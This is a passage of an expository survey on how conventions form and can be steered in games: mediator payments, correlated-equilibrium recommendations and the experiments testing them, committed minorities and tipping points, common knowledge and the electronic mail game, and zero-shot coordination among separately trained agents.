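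The mediator may not need to see the agents' policies. In a stag hunt on a grid, the agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the mediator saw only their recent movements. Its payments still led them to learn to chase the stag instead of the hares they chased without payments.

These successes are narrower than the guarantees for no-regret learners in one respect. Huang and colleagues judge the mediator by where the agents are at the last step, and its target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. Once the payments stopped, agents at the stag equilibrium would have good reason to stay there, but agents held at a target that isn't an equilibrium might leave.

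### Who could be the mediator?

Monderer and Tennenholtz had in mind parties with money and a reputation but no control over the rules, such as a computer network manager who can't change the communication protocols, or a broker who can't change how an auction house sells goods. Huang and colleagues suggest a social planner who subsidises joint ventures or the adoption of a new technology. A promise to compensate early adopters if nobody follows them would work like the promise to a lone stag hunter.

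An outside party must observe enough of what the agents do to know when a payment is due. It must also be able to afford every payment it promises, including those it never expects to make, and the agents have to believe its promises. Partial trust still helps. If a hunter thinks a promised payment of 3 has only an even chance of arriving, the promise is worth 1.5 to her, and she should hunt stag if her partner is more than one-third likely to do so, compared with two-thirds without the promise.

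For a payment to steer a software agent, it must also count towards the reward the agent learns from, and the agent's designer decides whether it does. A company could take an outsider's money without adding it to its agents' rewards, and the agents would go on hunting hare.

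## Can an announcement or a few committed agents move everyone else?

An outside party can try to change what agents expect of one another without changing their payoffs. It can announce a convention to everyone, or it can plant a few agents that already keep to one and let the rest adapt.

### Coin tosses and traffic lights

Suppose the two friends now have different tastes. Meeting at Luigi's is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, meeting at Fabio's is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. Always meeting at Luigi's and always meeting at Fabio's are both equilibria, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second. In the third equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet only 4/9 of the time, and each earns 2/3 on average.

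They do much better if they both watch one coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. They always meet, and each earns 1.5 on average. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by going to the other restaurant. On heads, B would have preferred tails, but B expects A to be at Luigi's, so B earns 1 by going there and nothing by going to Fabio's.

A traffic light does the same for two drivers approaching a crossing. Each wants to go first, but neither wants a crash. The light doesn't change how much they value each outcome. The driver facing red stops because she expects the other driver to go.

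Robert Aumann described such arrangements in 1974, and game theorists call them correlated equilibria. A device draws a combination of actions at random, and each participant learns only their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by departing from their part while the others keep to theirs. Nash equilibria are the special case in which each participant's action is drawn independently. Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, proposed widening Lewis's definition of convention to include correlated equilibria, provided that every agent wants their intended action to be common knowledge. Stopping on red fits this definition well, since a driver about to go through on green wants everyone to know it.

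### Private recommendations

Sometimes a device does better still by showing each player something different. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, studied this with a hawk-dove game, also called Chicken, in which each player either insists (hawk) or gives way (dove):

| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Play hawk** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Play dove** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

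If a coin toss decides who plays hawk and who plays dove, each player earns 6 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator chooses with equal probability between making the first player hawk, making the second player hawk, and making both dove, then privately tells each player her own part. A player told to play hawk knows that her partner was told to play dove, so she earns 9 by complying and 7 by switching to dove. A player told to play dove knows that her partner is equally likely to have been told either, so she earns 5 on average by complying and 4.5 by switching to hawk. Both players should therefore comply, which raises their average to 6.33. The instructions must be private because two players who knew that both had been told to play dove would each switch to hawk.

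The economist Roger Myerson proposed this kind of mediator, which could be a person or a machine. It only gives advice, unlike the mediators that steer no-regret learners by paying them to follow advice.

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people would take such advice. They had 192 people, mostly students, play 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. Everyone knew how the computer drew the recommendations, and the instructions stressed that following them was optional. Each group received one of four kinds:

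| Recommendations | How often the computer drew each combination | Average payoff if all comply | Share followed | Share expected if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Good"** | Hawk–dove, dove–hawk and dove–dove, a third each | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| **"Nash"** | Hawk–dove and dove–hawk, half each | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| **"Bad"** | Hawk–dove and dove–hawk, 40% each; hawk–hawk, 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
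| **"Very good"** | Dove–dove, 80%; hawk–dove and dove–hawk, 10% each | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The last column assumes that players randomise as they would in the equilibrium without a mediator, which pays each player 5.4. The "very good" recommendations are not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play dove can be fairly sure that her partner will play dove too, and so does better by playing hawk. People largely ignored these recommendations, which suggests that when they did follow recommendations, they weren't doing so just to please the experimenters.

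The "bad" recommendations are a correlated equilibrium, so a player who expects her partner to comply should comply too. But following them earns less than playing without advice, and people followed them barely more often than chance. So many players ignored them that complying no longer raised a player's average payoff.

Even the popular recommendations raised earnings less than they could have. Players with "good" recommendations earned 5.44 a round, compared with 5.39 for all players in the rounds without recommendations. If each player complies 73% of the time, both members of a pair comply only about half the time.

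Doubt about whether the partner will comply seems to explain part of this. In an earlier hawk-dove experiment, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, people resisted some of the recommendations when they played each other but followed them when they played robots that always complied. They still followed them when another person received the robot's earnings, so they weren't simply more willing to let a machine lose.

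### Focal arbitrators and the law

In his textbook *Game Theory* (1991), Myerson used the term "focal arbitrator" for someone who can determine which equilibrium people play by publicly suggesting it. The arbitrator doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because if the suggestion is an equilibrium and everyone expects the others to accept it, each person does best by accepting it too. An arbitrator can have more influence in situations with more equilibria.

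In Schelling's everyday examples, a sign in a department store can suggest where separated shoppers should look for each other, and a bystander can direct cars when a traffic light fails. Drivers tend to obey even though some have to wait and the bystander has no authority.

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams argued that law works partly in the same way. People usually explain obedience to the law by the threat of punishment or the law's legitimacy. McAdams added that people also obey because a well-publicised law makes one equilibrium stand out. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he thought one of his examples, a one-way street sign, could work without sanctions or legitimacy. A driver who expects everyone else to follow the sign has reason to follow it too, to avoid a head-on collision.

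Many disputes have this structure too. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, give the example of two neighbours who both claim a sliver of land. Each wants the land but would rather give it up than fight, so the dispute is a hawk-dove game, and both can learn from a court's ruling which of them will insist on the claim. The focal point theory doesn't apply if one neighbour would rather fight than yield, because the game then has only one equilibrium and a ruling has nothing to select.

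McAdams and Nadler tested the idea with 95 students. A student who played hawk earned $2 against a dove, who got nothing. Two doves earned $1 each, and two hawks lost $1 each. The students played about nine rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Some had no guidance, some saw the experimenter spin a pointer that landed on one of the two equilibria, and some saw a fellow student write a recommendation on the blackboard. This "leader" had either won a random draw or scored well on a quiz about a recent election.

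| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| **None** | 51% |
| **Spinner** | 65% |
| **Leader chosen at random** | 74% |
| **Leader chosen by quiz** | 76% |

(The first row shows how often students without guidance made the choice that the others were advised to make.) Even an obviously arbitrary spinner influenced students, those told to give way as much as those told to insist. The quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the experiment couldn't separate the two kinds of leader. With only two sessions for each source, the smaller differences are not very informative.

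The students also came to judge fairness by the recommendations. They rated opponents who played hawk much fairer when hawk had been the recommended move, even if the recommendation came from the spinner.

An announcement may help software agents less than it helps people. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, note that in theory it makes no difference whether messages name actions or start out meaningless, so long as they implement the same equilibrium. But agents have to agree on what a meaningless message stands for. The friends could just as well go to Fabio's on heads and Luigi's on tails, so if they haven't agreed what the coin means, they have a second convention to settle. People can settle it by talking, whereas two programs that have learned only from rewards would have to find a shared meaning by trial and error. An announcement can't affect a program that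 doesn't receive it as an input.

### Recommending a worse convention

An outside party may advise people to adopt a convention that is worse for them than an available alternative. In theory the advice can work, since anyone who expects the others to follow it should follow it too. In experiments, the share of players who followed such advice has ranged from 31% to 81%, depending partly on who gave it and who else stood to gain.

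Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, recommended the second-best of three equilibria to pairs of players, and 48% followed the advice. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007) report this figure in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, along with a figure of 31% for a similar recommendation in a different game studied by Jordi Brandts and Bentley MacLeod. Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, concluded that people resist a recommended equilibrium if it pays everyone less than another equilibrium would, or if it treats players in the same position unequally.

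In Brandts and MacLeod's *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, people did not follow recommendations to play equilibria that hold only if each player is certain that the other will make no mistakes. They chose more robust strategies instead.

Kuang and colleagues again tested a worse recommendation, using a simple matching game. Two players each chose *a*, *b* or *c*, and each earned 6 for matching on *a*, 5 for *b* and 4 for *c*. With no advice, all 20 players chose *a* in the first round. When the experimenter advised *b*, 9 of 18 players chose it.

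Advice that only half the players follow leaves them worse off than no advice. Two players drawn at random from such a group match half the time and earn 2.75 on average, compared with 6 if nobody had given any. A player should follow the advice only if she expects more than 6/11 (about 55%) of the others to follow it, so a group split in half is close to the point where either choice makes sense.

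Kuang and colleagues then added a third person, who made no choice and earned 5 only if the other two matched on *b*. Without advice, 61% of players now chose *b*, apparently out of concern for the third person. When the third person asked them to choose *b*, 63% did. When the same advice came from a neutral student, 81% did. Pairs matched on *b* 31% of the time after advice from the third person and 75% of the time after advice from the neutral student. The samples were small (32 players heard each adviser), but the result suggests that a company that profits from a convention might do better to let someone else recommend it.

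Recommendations can also fail because they favour one side. Schelling remarked that the white line down the middle of a road could be well off centre before drivers on the narrow side gained anything by ignoring it. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested how far this tolerance goes. Two players had to choose different actions, and one of the actions paid more. A computer chose at random which player to favour. The favoured players took the better action around 90% of the time. The others were much less reliable:

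| Payoff to favoured player | Payoff to other player | Other players who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 7 | 84% |
| **13** | 7 | 79% |
| **10** | 4 | 67% |
| **7** | 1 | 58% |
| **10** | 1 | 47% |
| **13** | 1 | 41% |

Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes, which leads some people to prefer that both players get nothing. That may be part of the reason, but in the two most unequal games a selfish player could also have disobeyed. When the payoffs were 13 and 1, about 8% of the favoured players did not take the better action. An unfavoured player who took it herself would therefore have earned about 1.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for doing as she was told.

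An announcement is most likely to work when it points to a convention that everyone prefers but is afraid to try. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, which used a version of the stag hunt, most people failed to reach the better equilibrium on their own, but most reached it whenever the experimenters recommended it. However, Kuang and colleagues cite two other experiments, with more complicated games, in which fewer than half the players followed advice to take a cooperative but risky option. A stag hunter has to be more than two-thirds sure that her partner will cooperate, so it matters whether she knows that her partner heard the announcement too.

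### Why a minority can be enough

Committed agents keep to one convention whatever the others do. Planting them changes what everyone else experiences, including people who would ignore an announcement.

A minority of committed agents may not be able to overturn a settled convention. Suppose people in a large town pair up at random for dinner each night, the two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, are equally good, and everyone goes to Luigi's. If each person knows what the whole town does and chooses the best reply to it, diners committed to Fabio's have to outnumber everyone else before anyone follows them.

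Most learners know much less than that. Suppose each ordinary diner goes wherever most of her last three partners went. If a share *q* of the town is eating at Fabio's, the chance that at least two of her three partners did is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If a share *p* of the town is committed to Fabio's, the total share there becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³).

When *p* is 10%, only the committed diners go to Fabio's at first. A few others happen to meet two of them in quick succession and switch, which makes the next person slightly more likely to switch. The share at Fabio's rises slowly to about 17% and stops there, because people are now going back to Luigi's as fast as others leave it. The tipping point is exactly one-ninth. Above it, for example at 12%, the share keeps rising until the whole town goes to Fabio's.

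Longer memories make the town harder to tip, because a run of unusual partners has less effect:

| Partners each diner remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| **1** | Any |
| **3** | 11% |
| **5** | 17% |
| **11** | 24% |
| **Very many** | Close to 50% |

The best-known prediction comes from a different model, the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a word for something. In the two-word version, each agent knows one or both words. A speaker says a word it knows to a listener. If the listener already knows that word, both agents forget the other one. If not, the listener learns it. Committed agents know only the new word and never learn the old one.

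Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a tipping point at just under 10% committed agents when any agent can talk to any other. According to the model's equations, a large population with 5% committed settles with about 89% of all agents still knowing only the old word. In a finite population, the new word will eventually win by chance, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the tipping point, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount. Simulations on random networks, and on networks with a few very well-connected agents, gave similar results.

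### An experiment with people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for a tipping point in human groups. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the members of a group met in pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, yet each group soon settled on one name.

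The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name and made up about 15% to 35% of a group. Groups with less than 25% confederates kept the old name, while in groups with 25% or more, most people switched to the new one. A successful minority could have just one more person than a failed one.

The result agreed with Centola and colleagues' own model, in which people make the best reply to a limited memory of past rounds. It also fits the table above, where a memory of 11 partners gives 24%. But ten groups are too few to estimate the figure very precisely, and it isn't a constant in the theory. People with shorter or longer memories should tip at a different share, and so should programs. Among language models, for instance, the share varies a good deal.

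### Where to plant them, and when

Committed agents can sway others much more easily before a convention has formed. If half the diners in the town go to each restaurant, even a tiny committed group makes its choice the convention. In one of Sen and Airiau's simulations of social learning, four agents with a fixed choice determined which convention a population of 3,000 learners adopted.

Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2013) developed this into a method in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*. They designed it for open systems, such as peer-to-peer networks, where the agents have many different owners and no one can reprogram them all. Their simulated agents had to agree on a whole vocabulary, with a word for each of several concepts, so there were far more than two possible conventions. Some vocabularies were less useful than others, such as when one word covered several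 concepts. A fairly small proportion of influencer agents that all used a good vocabulary led the population to adopt a better one, and more of the agents adopted it. Faulty or malicious agents could spread a poor vocabulary in the same way.

An influencer's place in the network also matters. If ten agents are each connected only to an eleventh, and every agent does what most of its contacts do, one committed agent in the middle converts all the others, while it takes six at the edge to convert the one in the middle. Real networks are less extreme, but Franks, Griffiths and Anand (2014), in *Learning agent influence in MAS with complex social networks*, found that very few positions in a typical network carry much influence, and that they could predict which ones from measurements of the network. An outsider who can't see the network, or can't choose where to place committed agents, will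 probably need more of them.

### From experiments to real populations

Centola and colleagues' participants had no reason to care which name the group adopted. They had used the old one for only minutes, and switching meant only a few failed matches. People who have built habits, equipment or an identity around a convention have more to lose, and may go on using it among themselves. The participants also met at random, so nobody could avoid the confederates. In most populations, people can choose whom they deal with and can disregard planted agents they recognise.

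The conventions in that experiment were also equally good. In the stag hunt, the number of committed agents needed depends heavily on the direction of change. Suppose each ordinary hunter remembers her last five partners and makes the best reply to them, which means hunting stag only if at least four of the five did. By the same calculation as for the restaurants, committed stag hunters must make up about 40% of a large population to move it from hare to stag, while committed hare hunters need to make up only about 3% to move it from stag to hare. A few stubborn or broken agents could therefore undo a good but risky convention that would take a large group to establish.

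As with payments, an outside party can withdraw the planted agents once the others have settled on an equilibrium. If the behaviour it wants isn't an equilibrium, the planted agents have to stay, and even then many ordinary agents won't join them.

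## How much common knowledge does coordination need?

A stag hunter who hears an announcement telling everyone to hunt stag still needs to know whether her partner heard it. Even if he did, he may doubt that she heard it, and she may worry about his doubts. Common knowledge would remove these doubts at every level, and Lewis made it part of his definition of a convention. Philosophers and game theorists have argued ever since about whether people can have common knowledge and whether they need it to coordinate.

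An announcement can change what people do even when it tells them only what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped her face. Neither guest moves at the first ring, because each thinks the other may be the only messy one. But if either had been clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Each guest can therefore infer that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, because neither knew that the other knew that someone was messy.

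### Lewis's public basis

Lewis wanted people who follow a convention to be right about each other. Suppose the two friends always meet at Luigi's, but each thinks the other goes there mindlessly. Each does best by going, and each correctly predicts where the other will be, but both are wrong about why. Lewis did not count this as a convention. Nor would he have counted it if each friend knew that the other chose sensibly but thought that the other believed she went mindlessly. The same mistake can occur at any level of beliefs about beliefs, so Lewis excluded it at all of them.

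Lewis asked only for reasons to believe, which nobody has to think through, and he derived the whole endless list of them from one public state of affairs. Suppose two hunters are standing together when a loudspeaker announces a stag hunt. It becomes common knowledge between them that they will hunt stag if:

- each has reason to believe that the announcement happened;
- the announcement gives each reason to believe that the other also has reason to believe it happened;
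- the announcement gives each reason to believe that both will hunt stag.

The two people who hear the announcement must also have reason to think that they share the same background information and standards of reasoning. Each then has reason to believe that the other has heard the announcement and will draw the same conclusion from it, and so has reason to expect a stag hunt. Each also has reason to think that the other can reason this way about them, and so on for any number of levels. Lewis later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate name, because what people have reason to believe in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

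### Aumann's definition

Game theorists mostly use a definition that Aumann published in 1976. Each agent's information divides the possible states of the world into groups, and she can't tell apart states in the same group. She knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the actual one. Two states are linked if some agent can't tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in the actual state and in every state connected to it by a chain of links.

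Aumann's model makes common knowledge easy to calculate but doesn't explain how players came to have it. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that game theorists therefore overlooked some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's theory, which deals with the reasoning that leads to common knowledge. In *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014), they built models in which players reason from stated premises and rules of inference. Players can show that a strategy is rational, show that it isn't, or fail to show either. Aumann's model has no third category, because each strategy is either played in some state or never played.

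Other philosophers think the gap is smaller. Peter Vanderschraaf restated Lewis's conditions in terms of possible states and proved that they produce the full hierarchy of knowledge. Giacomo Sillari added a record of what each agent is aware of, so that an agent believes something only if she has reason to believe it and is aware of it. This restores Lewis's distinction between beliefs and reasons for belief, but does less to answer Cubitt and Sugden's main complaint, which concerns the missing steps of reasoning.

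### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that if endless levels of knowledge are out of reach, having a large number of them can help no more than having none. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through a version with two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, who want to eat together at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working. He is at branch A on 51% of evenings and at branch B on the rest, and only Lizzi knows where he is on a given evening.

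The two friends each earn 2 if they meet at the branch where the chef is, and 0 if they meet at the other branch. A friend who turns up alone earns 0 at A but −4 at B, where she has to pay for parking. Even when the chef is at B, a friend should go there only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, which is the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

When the chef is at B, Lizzi's computer sends Joanna a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one goes missing. Each message has a probability *e* of going missing. With *e* at 1%, the computers send 100 messages on an average evening of this kind. Each friend sees how many her own computer has sent, and reasons as follows:

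1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi sends nothing and goes to A, since going to B could only hurt her.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, she is 99% sure that the chef is at A and that Lizzi is going there. Joanna goes to A.
3. Suppose Lizzi sends a message and gets no confirmation. Either her message went missing, with probability *e*, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that her own message went missing is therefore *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*), which equals 1/(2 − *e*), or about 50.3%. In that case Joanna is going to A. Lizzi is less than half sure of meeting her at B, so she goes to A too, although she knows that the chef is at B.
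4. Suppose Joanna gets the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, her confirmation probably went missing, which would leave Lizzi in the position described in step 3 and on her way to A. Joanna also goes to A.

The argument repeats for every further confirmation. After 100 messages, both friends know where the chef is, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet both go to the wrong branch. They earn 1.02 each on average, exactly what they would earn by always going to A without any messages. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − *e*) is above one half whenever messages can go missing.

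Aumann's definition leads to the same conclusion. Joanna can't distinguish an evening with no messages from an evening with one, Lizzi can't distinguish one from two, and Joanna can't distinguish two from three. Such a chain links every evening to one on which the chef is at A, so it is never common knowledge that he is at B.

Computer scientists illustrate the problem with two generals who will win only if they attack together, but who can communicate only through messengers the enemy may catch. They proved that this kind of coordination requires common knowledge, and that agents can't reach it by exchanging messages if delivery can take any amount of time. Programs in such systems can achieve only something weaker, such as acting together with high probability.

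### Being sure enough

Lizzi and Joanna would do much better if they switched off the automatic confirmations, because a missing confirmation makes the sender doubt that her message arrived. Without them, Lizzi would be 99% sure that her single message had arrived, and Joanna, on receiving it, would be sure that Lizzi was going to B. Both probabilities are above the two-thirds threshold. They would meet the chef on 99% of the evenings he worked at B, and their average earnings would rise to about 1.97 for Lizzi and 1.99 for Joanna. This works for any loss rate below one-third.

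In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a standard that allows for doubt. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on. Suppose each of two stag hunters has an independent 90% chance of hearing an announcement. A hunter who hears nothing doesn't know there was one and hunts hare. A hunter who hears it is 90% sure that her partner did too. She is also 90% sure that he is 90% sure that they both heard it, and the figure stays at 90% at every further level. Since this is above two-thirds, each does best by hunting stag after hearing the announcement. They will hunt stag together 81% of the time, and one will hunt it alone 18% of the time.

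The number of levels therefore matters less than the weakest belief among them. The hunters are always sure enough of each other to coordinate, though never certain. In the e-mail game, a player waiting for a confirmation is slightly less than 50% sure that her last message arrived, so she avoids B, which undermines every choice that depends on hers.

Monderer and Samet also showed that players who overlook small gains can still coordinate under the original mail system. Suppose the friends agree to go to B whenever they know that the chef is there, however many confirmations arrive. Lizzi would be tempted to break the agreement only when she got no reply, which happens on about 1% of all evenings, and breaking it then would raise her average earnings by about 0.01.

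The British economist Ken Binmore thinks that Rubinstein's result depends on the innocent-looking assumption that players don't choose whether to confirm a message. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, reports his work with Larry Samuelson on a version where they do choose. Players can then coordinate after any number of messages fixed in advance. For example, one friend texts a plan, the other texts "OK", and both turn up. Neither expects another confirmation, so its absence doesn't worry them. But the players could also settle on a much longer exchange, which Binmore compares to dinner guests edging towards the door and stopping repeatedly to exchange assurances that it's all right to leave.

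Letting players choose whether to communicate may not always be enough. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion survives more realistic timing and some meetings of more than two players, and that it may survive this choice too. A simpler solution could be an outside mediator who informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to tell the other. In *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”*, players with such a mediator can choose the risky option together if messages rarely go missing, even though each has only limited knowledge of what the other knows.

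### Loudspeakers and messengers

Rubinstein thought his result clashed with what people would do. If both screens showed 17 messages, most people would presumably go to B. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the calculation wrongly assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge. If Lizzi thinks Joanna is likely enough to go to B after a few messages, Lizzi should go there too.

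People pay attention to whether information is public. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments, which involved 1,033 people according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, a gamble that depended on a butcher making hot dogs. A messenger told some participants the day's price without saying whether the butcher knew it. Others also learned something about what the butcher knew, and a final group heard the price from a public loudspeaker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10% of those with only private knowledge took the risk, compared with just under half of those who knew something about the butcher's knowledge. More people took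 the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than after either kind of private message.

People could have made these choices without thinking about levels of knowledge. A loudspeaker might prompt people as directly as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm together. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) therefore asked people what characters in a story would believe. In one version, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, saw a car crash while gardening together. In another, Sally's roommate phoned to tell her about the crash and that Edward had seen it.

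When the neighbours had watched the car crash together, participants were fairly confident (76 out of 100 on average) that Edward would think "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". The average fell only to 73 for a thought with six levels. De Freitas and colleagues also presented a thought with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. After the shared sighting, 63% of participants said that Edward was still justified in believing it, compared with 23% after the phone call. In a second study with animations, the figures were 90% when two security guards saw each other witness a spill and 18% when each saw it from a separate hiding place.

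Most people seem to treat a public event as grounds for assuming any level of knowledge they might need, much as Lewis proposed. Some also mistakenly assume shared knowledge where none exists. Two of the researchers miscounted the levels when designing the second study, and the third researcher caught the error. Each study had only about 60 participants.

For an outside party, it can matter who hears news together. In a model by Michael Chwe, people will join a protest only if they are sure that enough others will. Suppose four people each require a total of three protesters, and each learns this about someone else only by talking to them. If they stand in a square and each talks to the two beside her, each knows of three willing people, including herself. But she knows nothing about the person opposite, so she can't be sure that her neighbours also know of three, and nobody protests. If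 the same four links are rearranged so that three people all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, each of the three knows that the other two also know of three willing people, so those three protest.

### Binmore's objection

Binmore argues that Lewis was wrong to make common knowledge part of the definition of a convention. In Aumann's framework, a fact becomes common knowledge only through a public event, an event that cannot happen without everyone knowing about it. Two people can create one by making eye contact. Binmore guesses that a large society never can, because its members can't all watch one another watching. Large societies still have languages, currencies and rules of the road, so he concludes that conventions don't require common knowledge. Richard Moore also attacked the requirement in 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

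Binmore thinks that requiring only common *p*-belief instead of common knowledge would help but leave essentially the same difficulty. He also considers knowledge secondary. Some young birds, for example, learn complicated songs from older ones and use them to decide who mates with whom, without knowing anything about what other birds know.

Binmore supports this with a bargaining experiment. Two players each demanded an amount of money, and both got nothing if their demands were too high together. Groups first played ten rounds against robots that steered them towards one of four ways of dividing the money, then thirty rounds against randomly chosen members of their own group. Every group settled on an equilibrium, but not all on the same one, and people tended to call their own group's division the fair one. According to Binmore, nothing in the experiment could have become common knowledge.

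Lederman goes further and denies that even two people looking at the same object can have common knowledge of it. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Judgements of height are slightly inexact, so Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looked 298 cm tall to her. Two hundred such steps lead to a mast of 100 cm, so it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out some of the heights in between, so the steps don't reach 100 cm. If Alice and Bob knew that no boat had a mast between 100 and 300 cm, for instance, the argument would fail at the first step.

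Lewis's best defence is that he required less than his critics suppose. Binmore's theorem is about knowledge in Aumann's sense, which is always true and leaves no room for doubt. Lewis required only reasons to believe, and the public state of affairs behind them could be a long history of driving on the right rather than a single event that everyone watches. Each driver has seen this history, has reason to think that the others have seen it too, and can expect them to draw the same conclusion. A defender could make a similar argument about Binmore's groups, whose members had reason to think that the others' rounds had gone much like their own.

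This makes Lewis's condition far easier to meet, but it doesn't show that a convention would collapse without it. Drivers who had never considered what others believed could still keep right because doing so had always worked. Shared expectations matter more when a group has to change all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on 3 September 1967, and drivers could not safely have learned the new rule from experience.

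### Agents without beliefs

Many learning programs resemble Binmore's birds more than Lewis's drivers. The berry-planting agents repeated actions that had earned them rewards and did not represent what others knew, but some populations still moved towards a shared colour. As long as agents keep meeting and are rewarded for matching, feedback can sustain a convention even if the agents have no beliefs about what the others believe.

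Such agents could even reproduce Rubinstein's result without doing any reasoning. Suppose two programs take the places of Lizzi and Joanna, start by going to B whenever a message has told them to, and learn separately what to do after each number of messages. The first program loses about 1 on average when it goes to B with no confirmation, because its partner is missing half the time, so it learns to stay away. The second then no longer gains by going to B after a single message, and the programs give up going to B after each higher number of messages in turn. With *e* at 1%, the first of these situations arises on only about one evening in a hundred, so the decline would be slow. A designer could prevent it by hiding the number of confirmations from the programs or turning confirmations off.

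Feedback can't help agents the first time they meet. Suppose robots pass on the left in half of all warehouses and on the right in the other half. Robots from the same warehouse never block each other, but two robots from different, randomly chosen warehouses will do so half the time. Neither has learned what to do when the other follows a different convention. A public signal would help only if both had already learned the same response to it, as corals have evolved the same response to the moon.

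People can sometimes do better, because two strangers who hear a new announcement can each work out how the other will interpret it. To do this, they need the shared background and standards of reasoning that Lewis's account assumes. Agents that can't reason about one another need something else in common before they meet, such as the method their designers used to train them.

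## What can agents with no shared history coordinate on?

Two agents trained together by self-play share a history only with each other. Robots from separate training runs can clash just like robots from different warehouses. As Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, some runs would teach robots to swerve left and others would teach them to swerve right. Longer training wouldn't help, because both habits earn the same reward.

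Researchers test for this problem with cross-play. They train the same program several times from different random starting points and pair agents from separate runs. If agents score much worse in these pairs than with their own training partners, the agents from different runs have probably settled on different conventions. Zero-shot coordination is the task of doing well with a separately trained partner without time to adapt.

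In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated drivers on a grid in 20 separate runs. A driver earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another driver. In some runs the drivers learned to keep left and in others to keep right, and a driver trained in one kind of run did badly when placed in the other. In another game, a speaker could use any of 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 6,840 ways (20 × 19 × 18) to give each landmark its own symbol, so two separately trained pairs are very unlikely to speak the same language.

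### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each gets its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The strangers know this, but the levers have no names, positions or marks that both could use as a focal point.

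Two agents trained together learn to pull the same 1-point lever every time. If either were paired with a stranger trained the same way, the two would pull the same lever only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

The strangers should pull the 0.9 lever. Without labels, a player can aim for "the lever that pays 0.9" or "a lever that pays 1", but the second description fits nine levers and she has to pick one of them at random. If both players use a rule that chooses the 0.9 lever with probability *p*, each earns on average

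0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

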